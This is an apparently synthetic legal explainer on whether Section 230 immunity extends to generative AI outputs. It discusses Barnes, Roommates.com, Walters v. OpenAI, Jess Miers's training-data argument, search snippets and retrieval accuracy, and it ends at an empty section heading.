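# Arguments for Applying Section 230 to Generative AI Outputs

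## Section 230 and the question of who creates an AI output

Section 230 is a United States law that protects online services from most lawsuits over what other people say on them. Congress passed it in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act (47 U.S.C. § 230). Its sponsors were Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat. Congress acted partly in response to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a 1995 New York decision which held that an online service could be liable for defamation. Under Section 230, if a customer defames a plumber in an online review, the plumber can sue the customer but generally not the review site.

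Generative AI fits this arrangement badly. In 2023 a radio host sued OpenAI because its chatbot, ChatGPT, had falsely linked him to an embezzlement scheme. No customer had written the accusation. Whether a company in OpenAI's position can rely on Section 230 depends on who, for legal purposes, provided the words, and most commentators say the company did. Those who disagree attribute the words to the people whose writing trained the model, the people whose web pages the system fetched, or the user who typed the question.

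### The statute and the Barnes test

Subsection (c)(1), the central rule of the U.S. Congress's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996), bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider." Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of online information.

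Because the definition includes the words "in part," a company that helped create content is a provider of it, even if others did most of the work, and Section 230 does not protect the company for that content. The definition also covers only persons and entities. A language model is neither, so a company cannot name its own chatbot as the "other" provider and has to identify somebody outside the company.

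Courts apply the rule through a test that Judge O'Scannlain (2009), in *Barnes v. Yahoo, Inc*, set out for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. According to her complaint, Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted Yahoo profiles of her with nude photographs and her telephone number at work, and strangers began to call and visit her office expecting sex. A Yahoo director promised to see to the removal of the profiles. Some two months later nothing had happened, and Barnes sued. O'Scannlain held that Section 230 protects a defendant only if three things are true:

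1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The plaintiff's claim would treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker.
3. The information came from another information content provider.

Barnes argued that her suit concerned a negligent undertaking, not publication. O'Scannlain rejected this argument for her negligence claim because removing material is something publishers do, and relabeling a claim does not change the duty it rests on.

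The maker of a chatbot plainly provides an interactive computer service, since the statute's definition includes any service that gives multiple users access to a server, and a defamation suit over a chatbot's answer treats the maker as a publisher. Some plaintiffs try to avoid treating the maker that way. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* discusses, the plaintiffs acted for a teenager who had killed himself after months of chatbot conversations, and they argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product. A court that accepts this argument may not need to decide who wrote the chatbot's words. In other cases, the main dispute is over who created the content. Yahoo could easily point to someone else, because everyone agreed that the boyfriend had made the profiles, but an AI company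 has no such obvious author to name.

A court may have to decide who created an AI output early in a case. Section 230 is a defence that the defendant must raise, but courts often rule on it at the motion to dismiss, when they assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Nobody has yet examined how the system produced the disputed sentence at that stage.

### Material contribution and neutral tools

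Taken literally, "in part" would strip protection from nearly every website, since every website arranges and formats what its users post. Courts have avoided that result by asking whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's 2008 decision in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*.

Roommates.com matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them. Before they could use the site, subscribers had to disclose their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, choosing from answers the company had written into drop-down menus. The site then filtered its listings and emails by those answers. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the required answers or the filtering against a housing discrimination claim, because the company had built the allegedly illegal criteria into the service.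 Section 230 did protect the company for an open "additional comments" box, where subscribers described in their own words whom they wanted to live with, sometimes in discriminatory terms. The box was what courts call a neutral tool, because the company had supplied a blank space and had not encouraged unlawful content.

A company can lose Section 230 protection even if other people supplied the raw material. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a neutral briefing for members of Congress, describes *FTC v. Accusearch*, a 2009 case about a website that sold confidential telephone records. Other people had obtained the records, but the appeals court held the operator responsible for developing them because it had solicited and paid for information whose disclosure was itself unlawful.

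A Yelp user gave the locksmith Douglas Kimzey's business one star and complained that a $50 quotation had turned into a far larger bill. Kimzey argued that Yelp had made the review its own by designing the star rating and promoting the review on Google. In *Douglas Kimzey v. Yelp! Inc*, Judge McKeown (2016) rejected this argument because the star rating was a neutral tool that reduced users' own ratings to a single figure, and sending the review to a search engine did not change where it came from. She adopted a distinction from an earlier case, *Jones v. Dirty World*, under which a service may do what is needed to display unlawful content but loses protection if it bears "responsibility for what makes the displayed content illegal or actionable."

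*Kimzey v. Yelp* offers AI companies some support. Judge McKeown treated Yelp's average star rating as user-generated data, even though it is new information that no single user typed. She also warned that a plaintiff can always allege "creation by transformation," and that accepting this theory would make Section 230's protection meaningless. But she sided with Yelp because the stars did not make the reviewer's words any more defamatory, whereas a chatbot that invents an accusation creates the defamatory content itself. McKeown also required plaintiffs who claim that a service fabricated content to plead facts that make the claim plausible, which is fairly easy for someone about whom ChatGPT has produced a false story found nowhere else.

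### How a chatbot produces an answer

Applying these cases requires some idea of where the words in an answer come from. The process runs roughly as follows.

- **Training.** The developer collects an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the public internet, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it becomes good at predicting which word follows a given run of words. The developer usually trains it further on examples of the kind of answer it wants.
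- **The prompt.** A user types a question or an instruction. The company normally adds standing instructions of its own, which the user does not see.
- **Retrieval.** Some systems then search the web or a database and place the documents they find beside the prompt. Others skip this step and work from the trained model alone.
- **Generation.** The model calculates how probable each possible next word is, the system selects one, and the calculation starts again with that word added. Selection usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can yield different answers.

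A generative model can write a fluent sentence that is false or that no one has written before. Suppose a user asks whether a particular locksmith is honest. A model trained on thousands of complaints about locksmiths may produce a convincing complaint about this one that no customer ever made. A system with retrieval might find a real review and repeat it accurately, or it might mix up facts about two people. The Congressional Research Service cites a suit against Microsoft in which the plaintiff alleged that an AI summary in the Bing search engine had mixed facts about him with facts about a man with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. The user might also have asked for a review accusing the locksmith of theft, in which case the accusation came from the prompt.

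Training data, retrieval and the prompt each support a different argument for protection. In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), the law scholar Jess Miers argued from training data that an output rearranges what other people wrote. Retrieval supports a comparison with search engines, whose snippets appeals courts have protected. Gray and Block, in *Beyond the Search Bar*, call chatbots "quasi search engines" for this reason, but note that they blur the line between finding and creating content. The prompt supports the argument that the user is the author and the model an instrument, much as a subscriber was the author of any text entered in the box on Roommates.com.

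The idea of a neutral tool can strengthen any of these arguments. The same prediction process can produce a recipe for one user and a libel for another, even if the company did not design it to favour libel. But neutrality was only part of the reason the comment box kept its protection. The company also left all the writing to its subscribers, which a chatbot company does not do.

The words "in part" are a problem for all three arguments. Several people can be responsible for the same content at once, so showing that authors, websites or users contributed to an answer does not help a company much. The company has to show that its own system added nothing material to what made the answer unlawful. This is easiest when the unlawful statement already appeared, word for word, in a retrieved page or the prompt, and hardest when it first appeared in the output.

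The Congressional Research Service's attorneys reach no general answer for much the same reason. They quote a group of scholars who place AI products on a spectrum from a "retrieval search engine," which Section 230 is more likely to cover, to a "creative engine," which it is less likely to cover. The attorneys compare a model that assembles facts into new material with the website in *Accusearch*. They contrast this with an appeals court's ruling that Facebook's algorithms did not develop the posts they matched to users. Section 230 might protect only some of a single product's answers.

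### Why most commentators hold the company responsible

Justice Neil Gorsuch gave the best-known statement of the majority view in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendation of Islamic State videos. He said that artificial intelligence "generates poetry, it generates polemics today," and that this content goes "beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content. And that is not protected."

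In the Supreme Court's transcript, Gorsuch is more tentative than the quotation suggests. He was asking Eric Schnapper, the plaintiffs' lawyer, what a series of premises would mean for YouTube's recommendations. He took his four verbs from subsection (f)(4), which lists the functions of an "access software provider," one of the kinds of interactive computer service. He supposed that a search engine that only performs those functions keeps its protection, and that a service has to do something more to become a content provider. As part of his account of Schnapper's argument, he gave AI-written poetry as an example of something more, then said, "let's assume that's right, okay?" The Court disposed of the case without interpreting Section 230, so it never ruled on whether his premises were right.

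It is also less one-sided than its fame implies. If digesting content is a protected function, the provider of a system that faithfully condenses a web page can argue that the system does only that. Schnapper disputed even this premise, saying that the list in (f)(4) describes providers of software, such as the firms that gave customers disks for going online in 1996, and does not extend to a service like YouTube.

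Perault (2023) published a fuller argument, *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, the day after the hearing. He asked whether a large language model "develops" content at least "in part", and found it difficult to imagine a court saying no when the model drafts a text on request or summarizes search results. Twitter, he pointed out, does not draft its users' tweets. He conceded that a court might well protect a company that uses the model only to rank search results or highlight passages in them. He is less careful in his account of Gorsuch, reporting the justice's assumption as a stated view.

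Perault did not welcome the result he predicted. He expected companies without protection to restrict their products, perhaps state by state, and small firms to suffer most because they could least afford the lawsuits. He considered an amendment deleting "in part" from the definition, which he thought would immunise models that generate illegal content in response to a prompt. This shows how heavily his reading of the present law depends on those words. He preferred a separate statute giving narrow immunity for about two years while researchers studied the harms. Perault now heads AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, shares his reading of Section 230 but opposes any such immunity.

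Cox and Wyden also think that their law does not cover chatbots. Wyden told Gizmodo so after reports that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was producing sexual images of children, and Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) records that Cox agrees a chatbot's maker has no protection. Cox's opinion is more striking because he was a director of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, when he and Wyden wrote about the law and AI (Wyden and Cox, 2023). Still, courts interpret the text that Congress enacted and give little weight to what its sponsors say decades later. In *Barnes*, O'Scannlain repeated another court's observation that "a law's scope often differs from its genesis." The sponsors' view is persuasive mainly because it fits the definition they wrote.

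The majority view does not remove immunity for ordinary hosting. In written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2026, one witness argued that the provider of an AI system should have no immunity for the system's own outputs, but accepted that a platform may still have it when users post things they made with AI. A company could therefore be sued over a picture it generated, while the site hosting that picture remained protected.

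American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* describes the law as unclear where the model itself creates the content. A 2023 Senate bill, S. 1993, would have settled the question by denying immunity for claims involving generative AI, but it did not become law. No court had ruled on the issue as of December 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, though judges have since faced cases involving advertisements that Meta's AI tools helped write. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host's case, OpenAI did not rely on Section 230. It won under ordinary defamation law, arguing that no one could reasonably have understood ChatGPT's output as a statement of fact. The Institute for Security and Technology sees this as a strategic choice, because a company that can win on other grounds has little reason to risk a ruling that Section 230 does not protect it.

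## Jess Miers's 2023 essay and the training-data argument

Jess Miers answered Perault and set out the training-data argument in an essay published on 17 March 2023 by Techdirt, a technology blog. She was then legal advocacy counsel at the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. *Generative AI, Section 230 and Liability* (Hendrix, 2023) lists Meta, Apple, Google and Amazon among the group's partners. Miers told Hendrix that the partners have no vote on the group's positions.

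### From training data to third-party content

The essay's argument has four steps.

1. Under *Roommates.com* and later cases, a service does not become a content provider merely by arranging or altering what others supplied.
2. ChatGPT continues text. Miers takes this description from the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, who says that the model adds a reasonable continuation based on the billions of pages it has seen.
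3. The output is therefore "entirely composed of third-party information scraped from the web."
4. Turning that information into a reply is "simply an algorithmic augmentation of third-party content," much like the snippets that courts have already protected.

The first step is settled law, and the second is a fair if incomplete account of the technology, but the third does not follow from the second. When a model trained on real complaints about locksmiths invents a new one, the accusation is the model's own, even though the patterns came from other people. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the essay, observing that a snippet is a package of meaning from a third party, whereas a language model works with much smaller units. The reader added that someone who ferments other people's water, yeast and malt has still made the beer.

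Miers herself told another reader that the remixing argument was not the strongest one and that she preferred to base the case on the user's prompt. She told Hendrix that "remixing" was a very reductive description of the technology, though she thought it adequate for legal purposes. She also accepted a limit from earlier cases, under which a service may edit what others provide as long as it does not change the underlying meaning. If YouTube generated a defamatory title that misrepresented a video, she said, the person defamed would have a viable argument that YouTube had materially contributed to the defamation.

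Miers concedes in the essay that AI companies face "an uphill battle" in court. She expected trouble from lawsuits that treat software as a defective product, and from a Fourth Circuit decision, *Henderson v. Public Data*, that she read as limiting protection to traditional editorial functions. She also thought a company would probably lose protection if it hard-coded unlawful answers into its chatbot. These concessions don't cover the more common case, in which the chatbot produces an unlawful answer that the company didn't intend and no third party wrote.

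### Walters v. OpenAI

The radio host's lawsuit was such a case. On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State. That day, Frederick Riehl, a journalist on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT about the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the exchange from the chat logs.

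Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into the chat, and ChatGPT summarized them accurately. He then started a new conversation and pasted only a link. His version of ChatGPT had no internet connection, and it replied that it could not read the document. When he entered the link again, ChatGPT summarized a lawsuit that did not exist, in which the foundation's unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer was accused of embezzlement. Riehl asked once more, and ChatGPT named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host and a friend of Riehl's. Riehl then requested the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT invented one.

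No third party seems to have accused Walters of embezzlement before ChatGPT did. The real complaint concerned the attorney general's investigation of the foundation. Riehl had typed nothing about embezzlement, and he mentioned Walters only after ChatGPT had. He searched online for similar allegations and found none, and the case number ChatGPT gave him belonged to an unrelated case. The model's knowledge ended in September 2021, so it could not have included a complaint from 2023. Perhaps its training data linked Walters, who sometimes spoke for the foundation, with the foundation's name, and also included many embezzlement complaints. That might explain the wording, but it would not mean that a third party had made the accusation. Riehl and Walters each entered the same prompts the next day, and neither could get ChatGPT to repeat the story.

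OpenAI's expert weakened Miers's argument by listing "generating never-before-seen content in seconds" among the core benefits of language models. The invented lawsuit also falls outside the limit that Miers accepted in her interview, because ChatGPT had no document whose meaning it could preserve. Riehl's first conversation is a much better candidate for protection, because every allegation in ChatGPT's summary came from the foundation's lawyers.

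The court never considered any of this. OpenAI first moved to dismiss the case on two grounds that Ballard Spahr (2024), a law firm, reported: Riehl knew that the output was false, and the terms of use warned of errors. The judge denied the motion in a one-page order, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*. After the two sides had exchanged evidence and questioned witnesses, the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on his blog, sets out its three grounds:

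- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position, knowing ChatGPT's record and its warnings, would not have taken the output as fact without checking.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. Nor had he shown that it knew of the falsehood or recklessly disregarded it, which he had to prove as a public figure.
- Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage.

Neither ground for the motion to dismiss was Section 230, and OpenAI did not cite the statute in its 2024 brief. The company told the court that the result would be the same for a newspaper, book or blog. A newspaper is responsible for what it prints, so the comparison is odd for anyone who thinks the words belonged to somebody else.

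Character.AI, the chatbot company in the *Garcia* case, did not plead Section 230 either. In *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan 2025), the policy researcher Pete Furlong called this "kind of a recognition" that the defence probably does not work for chatbots. Furlong worked on the case against Character.AI, and both it and OpenAI may have had strategic reasons for not pleading Section 230. Still, neither company made the training-data argument, though both had a strong interest in doing so.

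### When a model repeats its training data

The argument is stronger when a model reproduces a memorized passage. Suppose a blogger falsely accuses a locksmith of theft, the post enters the training data, and a chatbot later repeats the accusation word for word. The accusation came from a third party, the blogger. A person who copied the post onto another website would normally have Section 230 protection, and the company could ask why its software should be treated differently.

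Most of the litigation over memorized text concerns copyright. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors complained that Meta's Llama model could reproduce "small snippets" of their books. The judge called this theory of harm a clear loser, according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*. Section 230 could not have played a role in that result, because it does not apply to intellectual property claims. Defendants therefore cannot use the training-data argument in copyright cases, where plaintiffs are most eager to prove that a model copied.

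In a defamation case, the company would also have to find the accusation in its training data and show that the output had not made it worse. A search engine's snippet links to its source, but a model answering from training alone usually gives no reliable record of where a sentence came from. The company could rarely show all this at the motion to dismiss stage.

### Objections from Public Knowledge and Eugene Volokh

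Public Knowledge's *Sorry Sydney* rejects the claim that a model merely republishes its training data. It argues that the output transforms that material so much that calling the company a publisher of third-party content seems "frankly, disingenuous." In its analogy, someone who watches conspiracy videos on YouTube and then makes a video repeating their claims is liable for the new video and cannot blame the old ones. The paper argues that even if the people who wrote the training data, the company and perhaps the user all create the output together, the company would not be immune, because Section 230 counts anyone responsible "in part" for creating content as a provider of that content.

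The law professor Eugene Volokh challenged Miers's third step in *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. He observed that people also get nearly all their words from other people and learn how to arrange them by reading. Section 230 protects him if he reposts someone's text on his blog, but not if he writes a new libel, even if he copied each word from a different web page. In a footnote, however, he accepted that a program that accurately restates or summarizes its training data may still be immune, even if it changes the wording.

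He also considered how immunity would affect the person defamed. In an ordinary Section 230 case, the victim can in theory sue whoever wrote the post, although the writer may be anonymous or have no money. If a chatbot invents the libel, there is no writer to sue, so immunity for the company would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone."

In Walters's case, for example, OpenAI was the only plausible defendant. He could hardly have sued the unknown people who wrote millions of training documents, since none of them had accused him of anything. Riehl had asked for a summary of a real complaint and never published the false summary. Walters lost, but for reasons that would not defeat every plaintiff. Someone fired because their employer believed a chatbot's false story could show that a reader was deceived and that they suffered a loss.

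Some victims already go without a remedy because an anonymous poster cannot be found, and a defender of immunity could cite them in reply. But Congress left those posters liable when it protected intermediaries, while the training-data argument would protect the company where no author exists.

### Litigation costs, small developers and guardrails

Miers also defended immunity as good policy. She wrote in Techdirt that chatbots answer whatever people type, so developers without Section 230 would have to anticipate every harmful request. Malicious users, she argued, could bait a model into unlawful answers and then sue over them. She added that many developers of ChatGPT-like products were independent programmers who could not handle a flood of lawsuits.

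Miers's concern about cost applies even when companies would win. In Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*, the blog's founder, Mike Masnick, imagined a defamation suit over an automatic search summary. With Section 230, Google would end the case with a fairly simple motion. Without it, Google would probably still win because it did not know the summary was false, but it might first have to go through discovery and perhaps a trial.

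*Walters* went much as Masnick predicted. Walters, who admitted that he had not been harmed, sued in June 2023 and lost almost two years later, after depositions and an expert report. Goldman counted at least six defence lawyers from three firms. OpenAI could afford them, but an independent developer facing the same claim might have had to settle or withdraw the product. Goldman thought the ruling also disadvantaged small firms because the court judged OpenAI's care partly by industry practice, which OpenAI is large enough to set. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise warns that wider liability would entrench big companies.

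The case gives less support to Miers's claim that companies without immunity might stop building guardrails against harmful chatbot answers. Before 1996, internet forums had a similar reason not to moderate, because a service that moderated its users' posts risked being treated as their publisher. An AI company, however, cannot avoid responsibility for a chatbot's words simply by paying less attention to them. In *Walters*, the court counted OpenAI's warnings and its work to reduce false answers in the company's favour. Defamation law therefore gave OpenAI a reason to take precautions, whereas full immunity would have protected it with or without them.

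Public Knowledge answers the policy case by arguing that immunity shifts costs from a company to the people its product harms and to society as a whole, while the company keeps the profits. It agrees that large firms can bear lawsuits more easily than small ones, but says this is true of most industries. A national restaurant chain can better afford a food-poisoning suit than a local café, yet nobody proposes exempting the café from liability. The group would reconsider if the benefits of language models became clear and frivolous lawsuits were holding them back. It wrote this in 2023, when it described ChatGPT as mostly "a fun toy." The benefits are much easier to see now, which strengthens the case for some protection but does not show that people with genuine injuries should bear the costs.

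### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and its successors

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted to rule out immunity altogether. Their 2023 bill, S. 1993, applied to any AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data. Masnick objected that companies were building such systems into almost everything, so a search engine could lose protection for its summaries, and a social network could lose it for a feature that helped users polish their posts.

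He also asked why the senators needed a bill if Section 230 did not cover AI. The bill's existence proves little about what Section 230 covers, since legislators often act to remove doubt. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Nolan that Hawley had proposed the bill because he expected courts to stretch Section 230 as far as they could. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill in the Senate by objecting to it. Reason later called a blanket exclusion a big mistake, arguing that responsibility for an output can depend on the user's conduct and the developer's safeguards.

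Shortly before Section 230's thirtieth anniversary in February 2026, Representative Harriet Hageman released a bill that she called a reform and Techdirt called an outright repeal. Repeal would make the training-data argument pointless, because Section 230 would no longer protect even websites that host posts by human authors, leaving no protection to extend to generative AI.

### California v. Meta and the value of an early exit

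Courts can also make Section 230 less useful without narrowing what it covers. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) arose from thousands of lawsuits alleging that social media platforms addict and harm young people. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims but let others proceed. Meta appealed immediately, although federal courts normally hear appeals only after a final judgment.

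Meta's right to appeal before trial depended on whether Section 230 gives immunity from suit or only a defence to liability. Immunity from suit is a right not to face a trial, so an appeal after the trial comes too late to protect it, whereas an appeals court can still give effect to a defence to liability at that point. Meta pointed to the statute's words "no cause of action may be brought." Judge Jacqueline Nguyen read them as simply overriding inconsistent state laws, and on 10 August 2026 the court held that Section 230 is only a defence to liability. She added that Section 230 rulings are too closely tied to the facts of a case to qualify for immediate appeal.

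A company can still end a case by winning a motion to dismiss. If it loses, it can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, but the judge refused when Meta tried that with an earlier group of claims. Without that permission, the company must go through discovery and possibly a trial before an appeals court considers whether Section 230 should have stopped the suit.

In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), Masnick argued that quick dismissal, backed by quick appeal, is what makes the law work, because websites that fear years of litigation will remove lawful posts to avoid it. Cope made the same complaint on behalf of small services in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. She noted that the full Ninth Circuit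 had said in *Roommates.com* that Section 230 protects websites from "costly and protracted legal battles" as well as from liability. But EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, explains that parties could drag out a lawsuit indefinitely if they could appeal every ruling along the way.

The decision weakens the policy case for AI companies in particular. A review site with a routine Section 230 defence will usually win its motion and not need the appeal. An AI company relying on the training-data argument would ask a trial judge to accept a new theory that most commentators reject. If the judge refused, the company would face the expense that Miers and Masnick wanted Section 230 to prevent. The ruling governs federal courts in the western states, so it would not have applied to Walters's suit in a Georgia state court.

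### Miers's later position

In December 2023, Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak (2023) still maintained in *Provider Liability for Generative AI Companies* that the alleged harms of generative AI "do not present new legal dilemmas." By January 2026, Reason reported that Miers, then a law professor at the University of Akron, held a different view. She argued that chatbots "don't merely 'remix' third-party content" but are tightly controlled systems that express their developers' editorial framing. In her view, this makes the developers "at least partial 'creators'" of the output and puts them outside Section 230.

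This abandons the third step of her essay's argument. It may also help developers because the First Amendment protects editorial choices. But a company that claims the output as its own expression would have difficulty arguing in the same court that other people online provided it.

Miers has changed her reading of Section 230 more than her reasons for wanting to protect developers. She still thinks they need some protection. She finds it hard to justify liability when a company has built reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them, and she expects generative AI will eventually need "a new kind of immunity" designed for outputs with several authors. That immunity could, for example, depend on the quality of the safeguards, unlike immunity under Section 230.

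She has since defended chatbot companies on other grounds. In *Human Problems* (Miers 2026), she and three other legal scholars discuss *Garcia*, the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death. They argue that suicide has many causes and that the link between a chatbot and a death is usually too weak to support a negligence claim. A company can make this argument even if it admits that its own system produced every word.

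## Search snippets and Google's AI answers

The training-data argument fails mainly because nobody can identify the person who supposedly provided the words. When a system uses retrieval, readers can often identify that person as the author of a cited web page. For example, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its ordinary search results, cite web pages as sources for their statements.

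Section 230 protects a search engine that finds a page, picks out the passage closest to the user's question and shows it under a link. Google's AI Overviews start from the same question and the same pages. The argument is that an Overview is just a longer snippet, because Google's software has only chosen more passages, shortened them and joined them together, as publishers have always done with other people's writing.

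A judge could also assess this argument early in a case. Someone who sues over an Overview can attach it and the pages it cites, and the judge can compare them without hearing from experts on how the model works.

### O'Kroley v. Fastcase

Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name on Google and found an entry headed "Texas Advance Sheet." The text below it contained the phrase "indecency with a child," part of a case reference, an ellipsis and the name of O'Kroley's own lawsuit against someone called Pringle. He had never been involved in a case about child indecency. Judge Sutton (2016) explained for the Sixth Circuit in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* that the Texas Advance Sheet summarizes Texas court opinions and had listed O'Kroley's case immediately after a child-indecency case. People who clicked the link would have seen that the two cases were unrelated, but the search result alone showed the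 crime close to his name.

O'Kroley, who represented himself, sued Google and others for $19.2 trillion. Sutton held that Section 230 protected Google. Google's software had removed spaces and altered the font, and Google had kept the result up after O'Kroley complained, but Sutton regarded these as ordinary acts of a publisher. O'Kroley had a better point about the ellipsis, which seemed to tie him to the crime, but Sutton replied that it came from the Texas Advance Sheet's preview of the case, not from Google.

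This reply limits how much the decision helps an AI company. Google had reproduced misleading text that someone else had put together. Sutton did not say what would have happened if Google's software had joined the two cases itself, or had written a sentence saying that O'Kroley was tried for indecency. His remarks about editorial work might cover an added ellipsis, but it would be much harder to apply them to a new accusation.

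Miers relied on *O'Kroley* in her Techdirt essay, but she attributed more to the opinion than it says. She reported that the court thought snippets "could be considered a separate creation of content" and protected them anyway because they derived from third-party information. Sutton wrote almost the reverse, that a separate entity was responsible for creating the content. Miers also reported that the court concluded that the "contextualization" of other people's content is a function of an ordinary search engine. Sutton did say that developing content does not include the functions of an ordinary search engine, but he never mentioned contextualization. A ruling that protected a snippet despite treating it as new content would be a valuable precedent for AI companies, but *O'Kroley* did not treat the snippet as new content.

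### Obado v. Magedson and autocomplete

Miers's other search case, *Obado v. Magedson*, is a 2014 decision by a federal court in New Jersey. Dennis Obado sued over images and links that appeared in searches for his name, and over suggested searches such as "Dennis Obado and criminal." In the passages that Techdirt reproduces, the court held that the results "simply point to content generated by third parties." It protected the suggestions too, because they showed only that "other websites and users have connected plaintiff's name" with certain terms.

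Autocomplete resembles generative AI more closely than a snippet does, since the software predicts a phrase instead of copying one from a page. But the court protected the suggestions because it understood them to convey that other people had put those words together. Unlike a suggested search, a complete sentence accusing someone of a crime asserts something about that person, and few readers would take it as a report on what other people have been typing.

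### Four answers from one page

Suppose a local news site publishes an article falsely claiming that a locksmith overcharged dozens of pensioners. The article also correctly reports that police charged him with theft and that prosecutors dropped the charge a month later. An AI search tool that retrieves this article might use it in any of four ways.

| Type of answer | What the user reads | What makes it false or misleading | Section 230 argument |
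|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim quotation | The article's own sentence about the pensioners | The article's false claim | Strong |
| Faithful paraphrase | "He charged many older customers too much." | The article's false claim | Fairly strong |
| Misleading omission | "Police charged him with theft." | The tool left out the dropped charge | Weak |
| Added claim | "He went to prison for theft." | The tool made it up | Very weak |

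The quotation is an ordinary snippet, and *O'Kroley* covers it. The paraphrase is more open to dispute because the model chose the words, which Perault would say means the company developed the content "in part." The company has a good answer under the material contribution test, because the news site supplied the accusation that makes the sentence unlawful. Even Volokh, who rejects immunity for invented libels, accepts that an accurate restatement may be immune. The company would lose this answer if the model strengthened the accusation, for example by changing "one customer says he overcharged her" to "he overcharged her."

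The locksmith could sue the news site over the quotation or the paraphrase. He could not sue it over the other two answers, since the site reported the theft charge correctly and never mentioned prison. If Section 230 also protected the company for those two answers, he would have nobody to sue over them.

### Henderson v. Source for Public Data and misleading summaries

In *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and three neighbouring states, considered a dispute much like the omitted dismissal. It involved a website that compiled public records and sold background reports. The plaintiffs alleged that the company replaced the details of criminal charges with its own summaries and left out how the charges had ended. One plaintiff said that a report prepared when he applied for a job failed to mention that prosecutors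 had dropped several charges against him.

They sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies that sell such reports to take care over their accuracy. The trial judge ruled for the company under Section 230, and the Fourth Circuit reversed. On the claims about inaccuracy, it held that a company becomes a content provider when it goes beyond traditional editorial functions and materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The plaintiffs had alleged enough to meet that test, because they said the courthouse records were accurate until the company summarized them.

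The decision leaves room for faithful paraphrase, because an algorithm that shortens a record without distorting it has not contributed to anything unlawful. Miers therefore overstated the danger in Techdirt by worrying that the decision might expose "any and all publisher functions done via algorithms."

The decision's implications for ordinary snippets, which leave out nearly everything on a page, are less clear. A snippet that stopped after "police charged him with theft" would mislead in the same way as the background report. Courts could distinguish the two by what readers expect, since a snippet is visibly a fragment with a link to the rest, while a background report purports to describe someone's record. An AI Overview also has links, but it is closer to the background report because it is written as an answer to the user's question.

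### System design and the accuracy of AI answers

Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley argued in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that any analysis of Section 230 depends on a system's technical details. They opposed blanket immunity for AI and urged courts to consider which designs their rulings would encourage.

How a retrieval tool uses its sources matters a great deal. One tool might give the article about the locksmith to a model and let it write freely. Another might only copy sentences from the article. A third might let the model write a draft, check each sentence against the cited page and delete whatever the page does not support. The free-writing tool is the most likely to add a prison sentence. The copying tool has the best claim to Section 230, but it could still produce O'Kroley's snippet. A model that rewrote that snippet to say the two cases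 were unrelated would have spared him the problem, so a rule protecting only exact copies could discourage a useful correction.

The retrieval argument also depends on answers staying within their sources, and in 2025 they often did not. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers to news questions. The answers came from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, in 31% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did worst, with serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers.

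The 31% includes accurate answers that had no citation, so it does not measure how often the assistants invented information. The study did not test AI Overviews, and the models behind all four assistants have improved since. For Section 230, the source of the errors matters more than the overall error rate, because a company sued over a false answer needs to show that the falsehood was already on the page. The broadcasters' figures do not separate answers that repeated a source's error from answers that introduced one.

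### Wolf River Electric v. Google

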